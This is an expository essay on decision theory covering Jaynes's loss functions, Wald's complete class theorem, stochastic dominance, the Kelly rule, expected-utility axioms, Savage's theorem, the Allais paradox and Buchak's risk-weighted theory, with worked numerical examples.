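In his next chapter Jaynes kept the loss function fixed and varied the information. A factory makes 200 widgets a day and can paint them red, yellow or green, but all of a day's widgets must be the same colour. The manager must choose the colour before the day's orders arrive and wants to leave as few ordered widgets undelivered as possible. The stockroom holds 100 red, 150 yellow and 50 green widgets, so with no other information green seems the natural choice.

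Then the manager learns that daily orders average 50 red, 100 yellow and 10 green. Maximum entropy gives each colour a geometric distribution, and the expected shortfall for a colour with mean demand $\mu$ and stock $S$ is

$$\mu\left(\frac{\mu}{1+\mu}\right)^{S}$$

This comes to about 6.9 for red, 22.5 for yellow and less than 0.1 for green, so the manager should paint yellow. The manager then learns the average size of a single order, which is 75 for red, 10 for yellow and 20 for green. About ten small yellow orders arrive on a typical day, so their total is fairly predictable and the stock of 150 should cover it. Red orders are rarer but large, and two big ones on the same day could use up the stock, so red is now the best choice.

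Finally, the manager learns of a definite order for 40 green widgets. Jaynes wrote that the same equations still apply, with the green stock cut from 50 to 10. In *Unofficial Errata and Commentary for E. T. Jaynes's Probability Theory*, Van Horn noticed that Jaynes had relied on intuition here, against his own advice, and supplied the missing derivation. Under the robot's distribution, learning of one green order of that size doesn't change what the robot should expect about further green orders, so it can set aside 40 widgets and treat the rest of the day's demand as before.

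### How the best estimate depends on the loss

Estimating a quantity is also a decision, in which the possible acts are numbers. The economist F. Y. Edgeworth credited this idea to Gauss and Laplace in 1887, in a passage reprinted in the textbook chapter *Decision functions*. In his account, someone measuring a quantity should look for the value that is most advantageous to assign, given how frequent and how serious the errors will be. This may not be the value most likely to be right.

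Jaynes used the posterior density $k e^{-k\theta}$, for a quantity $\theta$ that can't be negative, to show how much difference the loss makes. Suppose $\theta$ is the time until a machine next breaks down. Short times are the most probable, very long ones are possible, and the mean is $1/k$. The robot has to name a single time $a$.

With squared loss, the best estimate is the posterior mean, whatever the posterior. Writing $m$ for that mean, Rougier (2017), in *Statistical Decision Theory*, proved this by splitting the expected loss in two:

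$$E(\theta-a)^2=(a-m)^2+E(\theta-m)^2$$

Only the first term depends on $a$, and it is smallest when $a=m$. If the loss is the absolute size of the error, a small increase in $a$ reduces the loss when $\theta$ is above $a$ and increases it by the same amount when $\theta$ is below $a$. The best estimate is then the median, where these two cases are equally probable, and here it equals $\ln 2/k$.

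For higher even powers, setting the derivative of the expected loss to zero gives a polynomial equation. With $y=ka$, which is the estimate in units of the mean, the equation for the power $n$ is

$$\sum_{j=0}^{n-1}\frac{(-y)^j}{j!}=0$$

An all-or-nothing loss gives every error the same penalty, except errors too small to matter. The best estimate under this loss is the value where the density is highest, so here the best estimate is zero.

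| Loss | Best estimate, in units of the mean | Probability that the true value is larger |
|---|---|---|
| **All-or-nothing** | 0 | 1 |
| **Absolute error** | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| **Squared error** | 1 | 0.37 |
| **Fourth power** | 1.596 | 0.20 |
| **Sixth power** | 2.181 | 0.11 |

If the mean is 100 hours, the robot might announce anything from 0 to 218 hours on the same evidence, depending on the loss function. Loss functions that raise the error to a high power penalize large errors so heavily that the improbable long times dominate the calculation.

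The draft of Jaynes's chapter has 2.025 for the sixth power. That can't be right, because substituting $y=2.025$ into the equation leaves 0.058 on the left-hand side instead of zero. None of the three corrections to the published chapter in Van Horn's errata concerns this figure, so the errata don't show whether the printed book repeats it.

All of these losses treat overestimates and underestimates alike, but in practice one is often worse. Suppose the loss for each hour by which the robot overestimates the machine's life is ten times the loss for each hour of underestimate. The best estimate is then the time by which the machine has a 1/11 chance of failing, about 9.5 hours if the mean life is 100 hours. The fraction is 1/11 for the same reason as in the batch problem, because the robot is balancing a loss of 10 against a loss of 1. Cressie considered losses of this kind essential for environmental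 decisions, such as whether to evacuate a town that may flood.

The choice of loss also affects whether the robot can convert its best estimate of one quantity into the best estimate of another. Under squared loss, the best estimate of $\theta$ is $1/k$, but the best estimate of $\theta^2$ is $2/k^2$, twice the square of the first estimate. Cressie warned that such conversions aren't optimal unless the relation between the two quantities is linear. Absolute loss is an exception, because the median of $\theta^2$ is the square of the median of $\theta$ when $\theta$ can't be negative.

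Squared loss is still the usual default. Rougier defended it by arguing that any smooth, symmetric and strictly convex loss is approximately quadratic when errors are small. This isn't quite true, since the fourth power of the error meets those conditions but has no quadratic term. The argument also doesn't apply to the breakdown example, where the errors are as large as the quantity itself. Rougier's own example of squared loss as a poor default is a Netflix competition to predict how viewers would rate films from one to five. Netflix scored every prediction by squared error, even though it would recommend only films with a predicted rating of five, which made a wrong five far more harmful than a wrong two.

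If the posterior is symmetric with a single peak, every symmetric loss in the table gives the same estimate, which is the peak. This may be why people who work mostly with bell-shaped distributions can ignore the loss function for a long time without trouble.

### The scale of the losses

Adding the same constant to every loss raises the expected loss of every act by that constant. Multiplying every loss by a positive number multiplies every expected loss by that number. Neither change affects which act has the smallest expected loss $E(L)$:

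$$E(\alpha L+\beta)=\alpha\,E(L)+\beta,\qquad \alpha>0$$

So the robot behaves the same whether the batch losses are 10, 1 and 0 or 23, 5 and 3, provided the cost of a test also doubles. The constant added to the losses can differ between states. If every bad batch costs the factory an extra £1,000 whether it ships the batch or scraps it, that £1,000 doesn't affect the choice.

Squaring the losses, however, leaves 0 and 1 alone and turns 10 into 100, which lowers the threshold for rejecting from 1/11 to 1/101. The outcomes keep the same order from best to worst, but the procedure also depends on the spacing between their losses. So a factory that knows only that shipping a bad batch is worse than scrapping a good one hasn't yet specified a loss function.

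### Wald's route to the same procedure

Abraham Wald reached nearly the same procedure in the 1940s without assigning a probability to the state of nature, which he treated as fixed but unknown. He compared *rules*, each of which assigns an act to every possible result, rather than asking which act is best after the data are in. The *risk* of a rule in a given state is its average loss over all the data that the state could produce.

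Suppose the robot must decide after testing exactly one widget, with losses of 10 and 1. There are four rules.

| Rule | Risk if the batch is bad | Risk if the batch is good |
|---|---|---|
| **Always accept** | 10 | 0 |
| **Always reject** | 0 | 1 |
| **Follow the test** (reject if defective) | 6.67 | 0.17 |
| **Do the opposite** (reject if sound) | 3.33 | 0.83 |

No rule has the lowest risk in both states, so the risks alone don't determine which is best. Wald therefore began by eliminating bad rules. One rule *dominates* another if its risk is no higher in any state and lower in at least one, and a rule is *admissible* if nothing dominates it. "Do the opposite" is perverse, yet none of the other three rules dominates it, though choosing at random between two of them does. If the robot flips a fair coin to choose between "always reject" and "follow the test", its risks in the two states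 are 3.33 and 0.58.

Wald's complete class theorem connects this with *Bayes rules*, which are rules that minimize the average risk for some prior over the states. According to Rougier's statement of the theorem, when there are finitely many states, a rule is admissible if and only if it is a Bayes rule for a prior that gives every state a positive probability. This form of the theorem also requires a finite list of rules to choose or randomize between, as in the batch problem. With infinitely many rules, some admissible rules are Bayes rules only for a prior that gives a state zero probability.

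Rougier's proof for two states can be drawn as a graph. Each rule is a point, with its risk in one state on the horizontal axis and its risk in the other on the vertical axis. Randomizing between rules fills in the area between the points. The admissible rules lie along the lower left edge of this area, where reducing one risk means increasing the other. For a given prior, points with the same average risk lie on a downward-sloping straight line whose slope the prior fixes. As such a line moves up from the origin, it first touches the area at a Bayes rule for that prior. Changing the prior tilts the line, and as its slope runs from nearly flat to nearly vertical, it touches every point of the lower left edge.

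In the example, the Bayes rule is "always accept" if the prior probability of a bad batch is below 1/21, "follow the test" if it is between 1/21 and 1/9, and "always reject" if it is above 1/9. The robot's own prior is 1/11, so its Bayes rule is "follow the test". "Do the opposite" is not a Bayes rule for any prior.

The theorem is remarkable because Wald's framework did not include priors, yet anyone who uses an admissible rule acts as if they had one. But the theorem doesn't determine which prior to use. It also starts from risk, which is already an expected loss, so it can't justify averaging losses to a sceptic.

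Jaynes welcomed the result but thought admissibility a poor standard. It takes no account of prior information, and rules that ignore the data can meet it. "Always accept" is admissible because any rule that sometimes rejects will sometimes scrap a good batch. An estimator that always gives "five" is normally admissible because no other estimator can beat it when the true value is five. A robot that follows the test but misreads one widget in a hundred is using an inadmissible rule, yet with the prior of 1/11 its expected loss is 0.76, lower than the 0.91 for "always accept".

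Statisticians haven't treated inadmissibility as a reason to reject a rule either. The most common estimator in applied statistics picks the parameter value under which the data were most probable. Charles Stein showed that another estimator dominates it under squared loss when several normal means are estimated together. Rougier suggested calling this result "Stein's bombshell" because it was so unwelcome. The dominated estimator is still the standard choice in large areas of statistics. Rougier noted that a statistician can know a rule is inadmissible without knowing which rule dominates it, but he advised against using this to defend an inadmissible rule to a client.

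### Why Jaynes put inference first

Statisticians who followed Wald often treated inference as one kind of decision. Jaynes thought decision theory was less fundamental than inference, mainly because symmetry and maximum entropy can be used to choose a prior, and he knew of no similar principle for choosing a loss function. Even purely commercial problems lack such a principle, since there is no settled account of how much an extra pound is worth to its owner. Critics had long attacked priors as subjective, but that complaint applies more strongly to loss functions. Two inspectors who agree on the prior of 1/11 can still disagree on the loss of 10.

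In Cressie's view, statisticians have put much of their effort into probability distributions and far less into loss functions, although a decision needs both.

Jaynes didn't consider differences between loss functions a defect. He remarked that people with very different priors tend to fight, while people with very different loss functions can trade. Under the two thresholds for the batch, at a probability of 0.2, a factory that sells widgets for brakes should reject the box, while a toymaker for whom a defect matters much less should accept it. They agree on the probability, and the toymaker can buy the box at a price that suits them both.

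The order of the seven steps also reflects his view that beliefs may influence desires but should not be influenced by them. An inspector who learns that a batch is probably bad may well stop wanting to ship it. But letting desire change the probability would distort the calculation. Suppose the probability of a bad batch is 0.08, and an inspector who dreads bad batches raises it to 0.12 out of caution. With a loss of 10, the correct decision is to accept the batch, but at 0.12 the inspector rejects it. The loss of 10 already accounts for how serious a bad batch is, so raising the probability counts that seriousness twice.

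A posterior that doesn't depend on anyone's preferences is also more useful. The factory, the toymaker and an insurer can all start from the same probability of 0.2 and apply different loss functions to it. They could do little with a report that someone else's robot had rejected the box.

### Whether consistency determines the procedure

Jaynes also made the stronger claim that consistency uniquely determines the whole procedure. For the first four steps, this is roughly the claim about Cox's theorem and priors examined in the previous section. The new part is step 7, where the consistency argument does establish something.

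The robot can choose a complete rule before any tests, or it can wait for the results and then choose an act. Rougier proved that minimizing expected loss gives the same answer both ways, but waiting takes less computation. Twelve tests can produce 4,096 different sequences of results, so there are 2 to the power 4,096 possible rules. A robot that waits only has to find the best act for the sequence it sees.

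An inspector who minimizes the worst expected loss does not meet this consistency requirement. If the inspector can randomize, the best plan on this principle before testing one widget is to follow the test result with probability 2/15 and otherwise reject the batch. This gives an expected loss of 0.889 whether the batch is good or bad. After the test, the same principle recommends accepting the batch with probability 1/11, whatever the result. Always doing that gives an expected loss of 0.909 in both cases. The principle therefore recommends different plans before and after the test, and the second is worse in both cases. Jaynes wanted to rule out this kind of inconsistency.

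The inspector's plan is admissible, so by Wald's theorem it is also a Bayes rule for some prior. That prior gives a bad batch a probability of 1/9. If the loss for accepting a bad batch falls from 10 to 2, the corresponding probability rises to 5/13, although nothing about the machines has changed. The inspector therefore acts as if the probability of a bad batch depended on the loss from accepting one.

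Other rules also pass the test. Suppose a robot has exactly the same beliefs as Jaynes's robot, including a starting probability of 1/11, but minimizes the average of the *squared* loss. It gives the same answer before and after the data, and it never uses a dominated rule when risk is measured in squared losses. Yet its threshold for rejecting is 1/101. Jaynes derived the rules of probability from consistency requirements that all concern plausibility, and this robot's plausibilities satisfy them.

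Jaynes could reply that such a robot isn't breaking step 7, because its true loss for a bad batch is 100 and it has written down the wrong number. That seems fair, but then "loss" has to mean whatever quantity the robot ought to average, which makes step 7 partly a definition. Giving the step more content requires a way to find the losses without assuming that the robot averages them. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern provided one in the 1940s, with axioms about how an agent ranks gambles.

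## From a ranking of outcomes to expected utility

A factory that knows only that shipping a bad batch is worse than scrapping a good one can still settle some cases. Suppose it ranks a correct decision of either kind as best, scrapping a good batch as middling and shipping a bad one as worst. If the batch is bad with probability $p$, accepting it gives the worst outcome with probability $p$ and the best otherwise, while rejecting it gives the best outcome with probability $p$ and the middling one otherwise. When $p$ is at least 1/2, rejecting is at least as likely as accepting to give the best outcome and never gives the worst, so the factory should reject whatever the exact losses are. When $p$ is between 0 and 1/2, the right decision depends on how much worse one mistake is than the other.

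### Stochastic dominance

Economists call this relation *first-order stochastic dominance*. One gamble dominates another if, for every outcome, it has at least as high a probability of yielding something at least that good, and for at least one outcome that probability is higher. Here are three gambles over a bad, a middling and a good outcome.

| | Bad | Middling | Good | At least middling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
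| **A** | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| **B** | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| **C** | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

A dominates B, because 0.8 is more than 0.7 and 0.5 is more than 0.3. To see why this settles the matter for anyone who maximizes expected utility, write the expected utility as a starting level plus two improvements:

$$EU=U(\text{bad})+P(\text{at least middling})\,[U(\text{middling})-U(\text{bad})]+P(\text{good})\,[U(\text{good})-U(\text{middling})]$$

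Both brackets are positive for any utility function that respects the ranking. A has the larger probability in front of each bracket, so A has the higher expected utility for every such function.

Neither A nor C dominates the other, since C is more likely to be at least middling and A is more likely to be good. If the bad outcome has utility 0, the middling one $u$, and the good one 1, then A has an expected utility of $0.5+0.3u$ and C has $0.3+0.6u$. A is therefore better only if $u$ is less than 2/3, and the table doesn't give the value of $u$.

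If the outcomes are £0, £50 and £100 and the agent is averse to risk, the second £50 is worth no more than the first, so $u$ is at least 1/2. That would settle some comparisons, but not this one. Economists say that one option second-order dominates another when every risk-averse agent finds it at least as good. Many people are averse to risk at some levels of wealth and drawn to it at others, so *Dynamic stochastic multi-attribute group decision-making based on fractional-order stochastic dominance criteria* (2026) uses criteria that settle more comparisons than first-order dominance without assuming risk aversion at every level of wealth.

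The case for never choosing a dominated gamble is very strong. Tarsney's *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) compares two tickets on a fair coin, one that pays $1 on heads and one that pays $2 on tails. The $2 ticket is worse if the coin lands heads. But if only the probabilities of the payoffs matter, the $1 ticket is as good as a third ticket that pays $1 on tails, and the $2 ticket pays more than this third ticket on tails and the same on heads. Russell's *Fixing Stochastic Dominance* separates the two principles this argument uses. The first is that a gamble certain to turn out at least as well as another is at least as good. The second is that two gambles with the same probabilities over outcomes are equally good.

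Russell also showed that the usual definition of dominance goes wrong when the agent can't rank every pair of outcomes. In his example, Inga wants good coffee and a relaxed atmosphere, and she finds the two incomparable. One café offers both with probability 2/3, but it is closed with probability 1/3, and then she gets neither. Another offers both, only the coffee, or only the atmosphere, each with probability 1/3. For each single outcome, the first café is at least as likely to give her something at least that good, so it dominates by the usual definition. Yet if getting neither is bad enough, she should go to the second. Russell fixes this by also comparing the probabilities of sets of outcomes, such as getting at least one of the two, which has probability 1 at the second café and 2/3 at the first. This problem doesn't arise with the three outcomes in the table, because the agent can rank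 them all.

People violate dominance when it is hard to see. In 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman offered people two choices together. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25 per cent chance of gaining $1,000, and the second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $1,000. The sure gain combined with the risky loss gives a 25 per cent chance of gaining $240 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $760. The opposite choices give the same chances of gaining $250 and losing $750. According to *Decision Making Under Multidimensional Risk* (2026), at least 28 per cent of participants in this and a later experiment chose the dominated combination. The paper also proves that only someone who evaluates all their risks together can always respect dominance. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) classes such violations as errors rather than attitudes to risk. This seems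 right, since nobody wants to be $10 poorer in every case.

A person who respects dominance can still choose in many different ways. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) treats respect for dominance as a theory of its own, called "coherence only", which includes expected money, expected utility and several of their rivals as special cases.

### Expected money and the long run

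Some familiar rules give an answer in every such case using only probabilities and sums of money. The simplest is to maximize expected money. In the St Petersburg game, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads and wins £$2^n$ if that takes $n$ tosses. The expected payoff is

$$\tfrac12\cdot2+\tfrac14\cdot4+\tfrac18\cdot8+\dots=1+1+1+\dots$$

which is infinite, so a person who maximizes expected money should give up any finite sum to play. Hardly anyone would pay even £50. Part of the explanation is that no casino could honour the larger prizes. If the casino has only $2^{20}$ pounds, a little over a million, the expected payoff is just £21.

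Daniel Bernoulli explained this in 1738 by proposing that an extra pound is worth less to someone who already has many. If utility is the logarithm of wealth, every doubling of wealth is worth the same, and the unlimited game is worth only £4 to a person with no other money. Maximizing expected money also assumes a utility function, one in which the second million is worth exactly as much as the first. In the choice between A and C, with outcomes of £0, £50 and £100, this sets $u$ at 1/2 and so selects A.

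A logarithmic utility function doesn't fully solve the problem, because the expected utility is still infinite if the prizes grow fast enough. Only a utility function with an upper limit rules out every such game, and Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, objected that nothing in the theory justifies any particular limit. Dominance can still rank some of these games. The Leningrad game is clearly better than the St Petersburg game because every prize is one unit larger, although both have infinite expectation.

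Other gambles have no expectation at all. The Pasadena game alternates gains and losses so that the total depends on the order in which they are added. Wilkinson (2026), in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, argued that our evidence plausibly supports a distribution of this kind for the total value of humanity's future. If so, ranking acts only by the expected total would imply that no real option is ever better than any other. Wilkinson showed that a strong enough extension of expected value theory can still compare these options.

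Another common argument for maximizing an expectation relies on the long run. Compare a coin toss that pays 3 units or nothing with a sure payment of 1. Over 100 independent choices, someone who always takes the toss will collect about 150 units, and the chance of ending with less than the 100 units from always taking the sure payment is about 4 in 10,000. By the law of large numbers, that chance goes to zero as the number of choices grows.

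As Easwaran pointed out, a good sequence of choices can contain bad ones, so the argument doesn't show that each choice is right. Any actual sequence is also finite, so even after 100 tosses there is some chance of doing worse, and we need a reason to accept that chance. A high probability of doing better isn't a good enough reason. Suppose a bet gains 1 unit with probability 0.9999 and otherwise loses a million. Someone who takes it 100 times has a 99 per cent chance of coming out ahead, but each bet has an expected loss of about 99 units. To explain why the rare disaster matters here and the rare bad run of tosses doesn't, we have to weigh probabilities against amounts, which is what the argument was supposed to justify.

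Paul Samuelson made a related point in 1963. A colleague had refused a single coin toss that would win him $200 or lose him $100, but said he would take a hundred of them. Samuelson proved that an expected-utility maximizer who would refuse the single toss at every level of wealth he might reach along the way must also refuse the hundred. He would refuse the last toss however the first ninety-nine turned out, so he would rather take ninety-nine than a hundred. By the same argument he would rather take ninety-eight than ninety-nine, and so on down to none.

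### The Kelly rule

The long-run argument also assumes that winnings add up. For someone who keeps betting a share of their capital, they multiply, and the law of large numbers then supports a different rule. John Kelly, a physicist at Bell Labs, published it in 1956. Suppose a gambler can bet repeatedly at even odds and wins with probability 0.6. If she stakes a fraction $f$ of her capital each time, a win multiplies her capital by $1+f$ and a loss by $1-f$. Over many bets, the average growth of the logarithm of her capital per bet approaches

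$$g(f)=0.6\ln(1+f)+0.4\ln(1-f)$$

This is largest when $0.6/(1+f)=0.4/(1-f)$, which gives $f=0.2$, so the gambler should stake 20 per cent of whatever she has. The table shows capital after 100 bets as a multiple of the starting amount.

| Stake each time | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 7.2 | 4.5 |
| **20%** | 50 | 7.5 |
| **50%** | 13,781 | 0.03 |
| **100%** | about 83 million | 0 |

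A gambler who maximizes expected money stakes everything on every bet, which almost certainly ruins her. Even if she stakes only half her capital each time, a few very lucky runs make the mean enormous, while the typical gambler loses 97 per cent of her capital.

The Kelly rule, which looks much more sensible, maximizes $g$. This is the same as maximizing expected utility with Bernoulli's logarithm, so the rule assumes a utility function even though it seems to mention only probabilities and growth. Samuelson objected for years to recommending it to everybody, and he restated the objection in 1979. If the gambler's utility is the square root of her capital, the same calculation gives a stake of 38 per cent, however many bets are still to come. If her utility is minus one divided by her capital, it gives 10 per cent. The square-root gambler knows that after many bets she will very probably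 have less than a Kelly bettor, but she accepts this for the sake of the runs in which she has far more. By her own utility function, she loses more by switching to the Kelly stake of 20 per cent for a hundred bets than for one.

Defenders of the rule reply that they never assumed a logarithmic utility. Kelly wrote that the logarithm had nothing to do with how the gambler valued money, and appears because logarithms of capital add up over repeated bets. Leo Breiman proved in 1961 that, in the long run, the Kelly bettor almost surely overtakes anyone who follows an essentially different strategy. More recently, the physicist Ole Peters has argued that a person who lives through only one sequence of outcomes should consider growth over time rather than an average over possible outcomes.

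The mathematics behind these replies is correct, but it doesn't answer Samuelson. After any finite number of bets, neither strategy dominates the other. The gambler who stakes 38 per cent has the better best case, and the Kelly bettor has the better worst case, so choosing between them requires a judgment about the value of rare outcomes. Someone who wants the highest typical result in the long run, and doesn't mind missing the lucky runs, has good reason to follow Kelly, but that preference can't be derived from the win probability of 0.6.

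### Measuring utility with lotteries

The number for the middling outcome can come from a person's choices under uncertainty. Choices between tea, coffee and milk reveal only an order, and any set of numbers in that order fits them equally well, so early in the twentieth century economists such as Vilfredo Pareto doubted that the number meant anything. Frank Ramsey saw in 1926 that choices under uncertainty reveal more, and von Neumann and Morgenstern published a simpler version of the idea in 1944.

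*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes how to assign utilities to outcomes. The bad outcome gets a utility of 0 and the good one a utility of 1, which is as arbitrary as using 0 and 100 for the freezing and boiling points of water. The agent is then offered a choice between the middling outcome for certain and a lottery that yields the good outcome with probability $x$ and otherwise the bad one. The utility of the middling outcome is the value of $x$ at which the agent is indifferent. For an outcome better than the good one, the lottery is between that outcome and the bad one. If the agent is indifferent between the good outcome for certain and a lottery with equal chances of the better outcome and the bad one, the better outcome has a utility of 2.

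Suppose a warehouse manager considers shipping a bad batch ten times as serious as scrapping a good one. She will be indifferent between scrapping a good batch and a lottery with a 1/10 chance of shipping a bad one, so her $u$ is 0.9 and she should choose C over A. If she considers shipping a bad batch only twice as serious, her $u$ is 0.5 and she should choose A.

The method works only if the agent's preferences among lotteries meet the consistency conditions of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which the textbook lists as five axioms.

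- *Completeness.* Of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
- *Transitivity.* An agent who prefers the first of three lotteries to the second, and the second to the third, prefers the first to the third. Indifference carries over in the same way.
- *Continuity.* Suppose the first of three is better than the second and the second better than the third. Then mixing a small enough chance of the worst into the best still leaves something better than the middle one, and mixing a small enough chance of the best into the worst leaves something worse than it.
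- *Independence.* If the agent finds one lottery at least as good as another, this stays true when each is mixed, in the same proportion, with the same third lottery.
- *Reduction.* The agent is indifferent between lotteries that give the same outcomes with the same final probabilities, however many stages they have.

An agent's preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value ranks all lotteries as the agent does. The function is unique except for the choice of unit and zero point.

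Independence is the axiom that makes the ranking an average. To see how, take the manager with $u=0.9$ and gamble C, which gives the middling outcome with probability 0.6. She is indifferent between that outcome and a lottery with a 0.9 chance of the good one. By independence, she can put the lottery in place of the outcome inside C without making C better or worse. By reduction, the result is equivalent to a plain lottery between good and bad, in which the chance of good is

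$$0.3+0.6\times0.9=0.84$$

The same substitution turns A into a 0.77 chance of good. She prefers the larger chance, so she prefers C. These chances, 0.84 for C and 0.77 for A, are the expected utilities because she replaced each outcome separately and its value didn't depend on what else was in the gamble. Without independence, an agent could satisfy the other axioms and still rank lotteries by a curved function of the probabilities.

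The usual argument for independence is that the outcomes of a lottery never occur together. Suppose the manager tosses a coin and receives a fixed prize on heads or a choice between two gambles on tails. If the coin lands tails, the prize she would have received on heads seems irrelevant to which gamble she should choose.

The axioms put few limits on a single choice. Tarsney noted that an agent can prefer one gamble to another without violating the axioms, as long as the second doesn't dominate the first. So someone who cares only about saving lives, and counts every life equally, may choose a 51 per cent chance of saving 10 people over a 50 per cent chance of saving 1,000. But the axioms do limit which choices can be combined. A manager who prefers A to C must have a $u$ below 2/3, so she must also prefer a 70 per cent chance of the good outcome to the middling one for certain.

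Each axiom has critics. Bradley (2015), in *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, accepted the standard theory for agents who have reached a judgment on everything relevant to the decision, but thought that people rarely do this and that rationality doesn't require it. Meacham and Weisberg, in *Rejecting Representationalism*, argued that theorems of this type can't justify maximizing expected utility even if the axioms are sound. The theorem shows that one can describe the agent as maximizing the expectation of some function. We need a further argument to show that this function measures how much she wants each outcome.

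### Savage's theorem

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries have known probabilities, but the probabilities of a batch's possible states aren't known. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage showed how to derive both probabilities and utilities from preferences among acts, where an act assigns an outcome to each state of nature.

He derives probabilities from choices about where to place a prize. Suppose the manager would rather receive £100 if a fair die shows six than if the batch is bad. Then she considers a bad batch less likely than a six. One can narrow her probability for a bad batch to a single number by dividing the possibilities into ever finer events and asking the same question about each. Her preferences among acts then fix her utilities, much as preferences among lotteries do. The £100 must be worth the same to her whether the batch is good or bad, or more than one pair of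 probabilities and utilities will fit her choices.

Savage's counterpart to independence is the *sure-thing principle*. If two acts give the same outcomes in some states, those states shouldn't affect which act the agent prefers. The value of an act is therefore a sum with one term for each state. Other axioms ensure that the ranking of outcomes doesn't vary with the state, and that there are enough events to make the agent's probabilities unique.

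Savage's theorem derives probabilities from preferences. Jaynes wanted to establish probability before bringing in preferences, so his step of minimizing expected loss needs a separate justification.

### The Allais choices

Maurice Allais published the best-known case against independence in 1953. In modern versions, someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets, and the agent chooses between options 1A and 1B, then separately between 2A and 2B.

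| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1A** | £1 million | £1 million | £1 million |
| **1B** | nothing | £5 million | £1 million |
| **2A** | £1 million | £1 million | nothing |
| **2B** | nothing | £5 million | nothing |

Many people choose 1A, because they don't want to risk a certain fortune, and 2B, because a 10 per cent chance of £5 million seems better than an 11 per cent chance of £1 million. No utility function gives both choices. Choosing 1A requires

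$$0.11\,U(1)>0.10\,U(5)+0.01\,U(0)$$

and choosing 2B requires the reverse. The table makes the reason visible. The two choices differ only in the last column, where the options within each choice are identical, so by the sure-thing principle that column should make no difference.

Savage first chose 1A and 2B when Allais put the question to him. After arranging the tickets in a table like this one, he decided he had made a mistake and changed his second choice to 2A. Others keep their choices and redescribe the outcomes. Getting nothing after turning down a certain million may be worse than getting nothing in a gamble that would probably have failed anyway. If so, the two "nothings" on ticket 1 are different outcomes and the contradiction disappears. Redescribing the outcomes also made sense of Emily's mugs, and it is fair when the agent really cares about the difference. But if one can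 add such differences freely, no pattern of choice will count against the theory.

*Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) examines tests of independence when people's choices vary at random, and notes that any such test requires some assumption about the randomness. What the experiments show about people's preferences therefore depends partly on that assumption. But even if every reversal in the laboratory were noise, someone could still reflect on the table and endorse 1A and 2B.

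Lara Buchak's *Risk and Rationality* (2013) defends such a person. In her theory, the agent has a third function, $r$, besides probability and utility. It adjusts the probabilities in front of the improvements in the formula for expected utility:

$$REU=U(\text{bad})+r\big(P(\text{at least middling})\big)[U(\text{middling})-U(\text{bad})]+r\big(P(\text{good})\big)[U(\text{good})-U(\text{middling})]$$

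Here $r$ rises from 0 to 1 as the probability rises from 0 to 1. If $r(p)=p$, this is ordinary expected utility. If $r(p)=p^2$, an improvement that isn't certain gets a weight smaller than its probability, so the agent gives extra weight to the worse outcomes. Because $r$ is increasing, the agent still prefers a gamble to any gamble it dominates.

Suppose the agent assigns a utility of 0 to nothing, 1 to £1 million and 2 to £5 million, and that $r(p)=p^2$. Then 1A has a value of 1 and 1B a value of $0.99^2+0.10^2$, about 0.990, so she chooses 1A. 2A has a value of about 0.012 and 2B a value of 0.020, so she chooses 2B. With the same $r$, the critical value of $u$ between gambles A and C falls from 2/3 to about 0.48. So at $u=0.5$, two agents who agree on every probability and every utility can still choose differently, one taking A and the other C.

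Critics reply that the agent will sometimes pay to avoid free information. Suppose an official offers, before she makes the first choice, to announce whether the ticket is one of 12 to 100. If it is, she gets £1 million either way. If it isn't, she must choose between a certain £1 million and a 10/11 chance of £5 million. She will take the gamble, which is worth $2\times(10/11)^2$, or about 1.65. Accepting the announcement is therefore equivalent to choosing 1B, which she ranks below 1A, so if she foresees this she should refuse to listen. An expected-utility maximizer never has a reason to refuse free information of this kind. The inspector who minimized the worst expected loss had a similar problem, because the plan that seemed best before a test no longer seemed best after it.

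Buchak accepted that her agents may turn down free evidence. She argued that this can be rational, because evidence may mislead and a risk-averse person can reasonably want to avoid being misled. In 2017, Johanna Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg objected that people face many risks besides the choice at hand, and that on one natural way of including them, Buchak's model no longer gives the Allais choices. This is harder for her to accept than agents turning down evidence, since the Allais choices are a large part of the reason for adopting her theory.

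### Easwaran's trade-offs

Easwaran tried to justify expected utility by taking probabilities and utilities as given and asking which preferences they require, rather than deriving them from preferences. For the probabilities, he could appeal to Cox and Jaynes, but he considered their assumptions strong. He preferred James Joyce's argument that beliefs that break the rules of probability are further from the truth than they need to be. For the utilities, he assumed that differences in value between outcomes make sense before any gambles are considered.

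The construction starts with the very weak principle that an agent should prefer one act to another if its outcome is better in every state. Easwaran then added cases in which the agent should be indifferent between two acts. In the first kind, the acts give the same outcomes in equally probable states. Together with the starting principle, these cases give roughly stochastic dominance, although Russell later showed that one step Easwaran asserted here doesn't hold in general.

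The second kind of indifference comes from trade-offs. Suppose one act is better than another by some amount in one set of states, worse by the same amount in a second set, and equal everywhere else. If the two sets are equally probable, the agent should be indifferent between the two acts.

In the earlier choice between a sure payment of 1 unit and a coin toss that pays 3 on heads and nothing on tails, neither option dominates. But moving 1.5 units from heads to tails turns the toss into a sure 1.5, and by the trade-off principle the agent should be indifferent to that change. A sure 1.5 is better than a sure 1 in every state, so the toss is better too. Easwaran proved that steps of this kind reproduce every strict preference of expected utility theory for acts on the same states whose utilities have finite limits, provided that every event can be split into less probable parts. He also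 proved that the principles never conflict with each other when utilities are real numbers and probabilities obey the standard rules.

The method can also compare acts that expected utility can't. A St Petersburg game with an added coin toss that wins $3 or loses $1 is better than the game alone, because moving $1.50 from heads to tails leaves the player at least $0.50 better off in every state.

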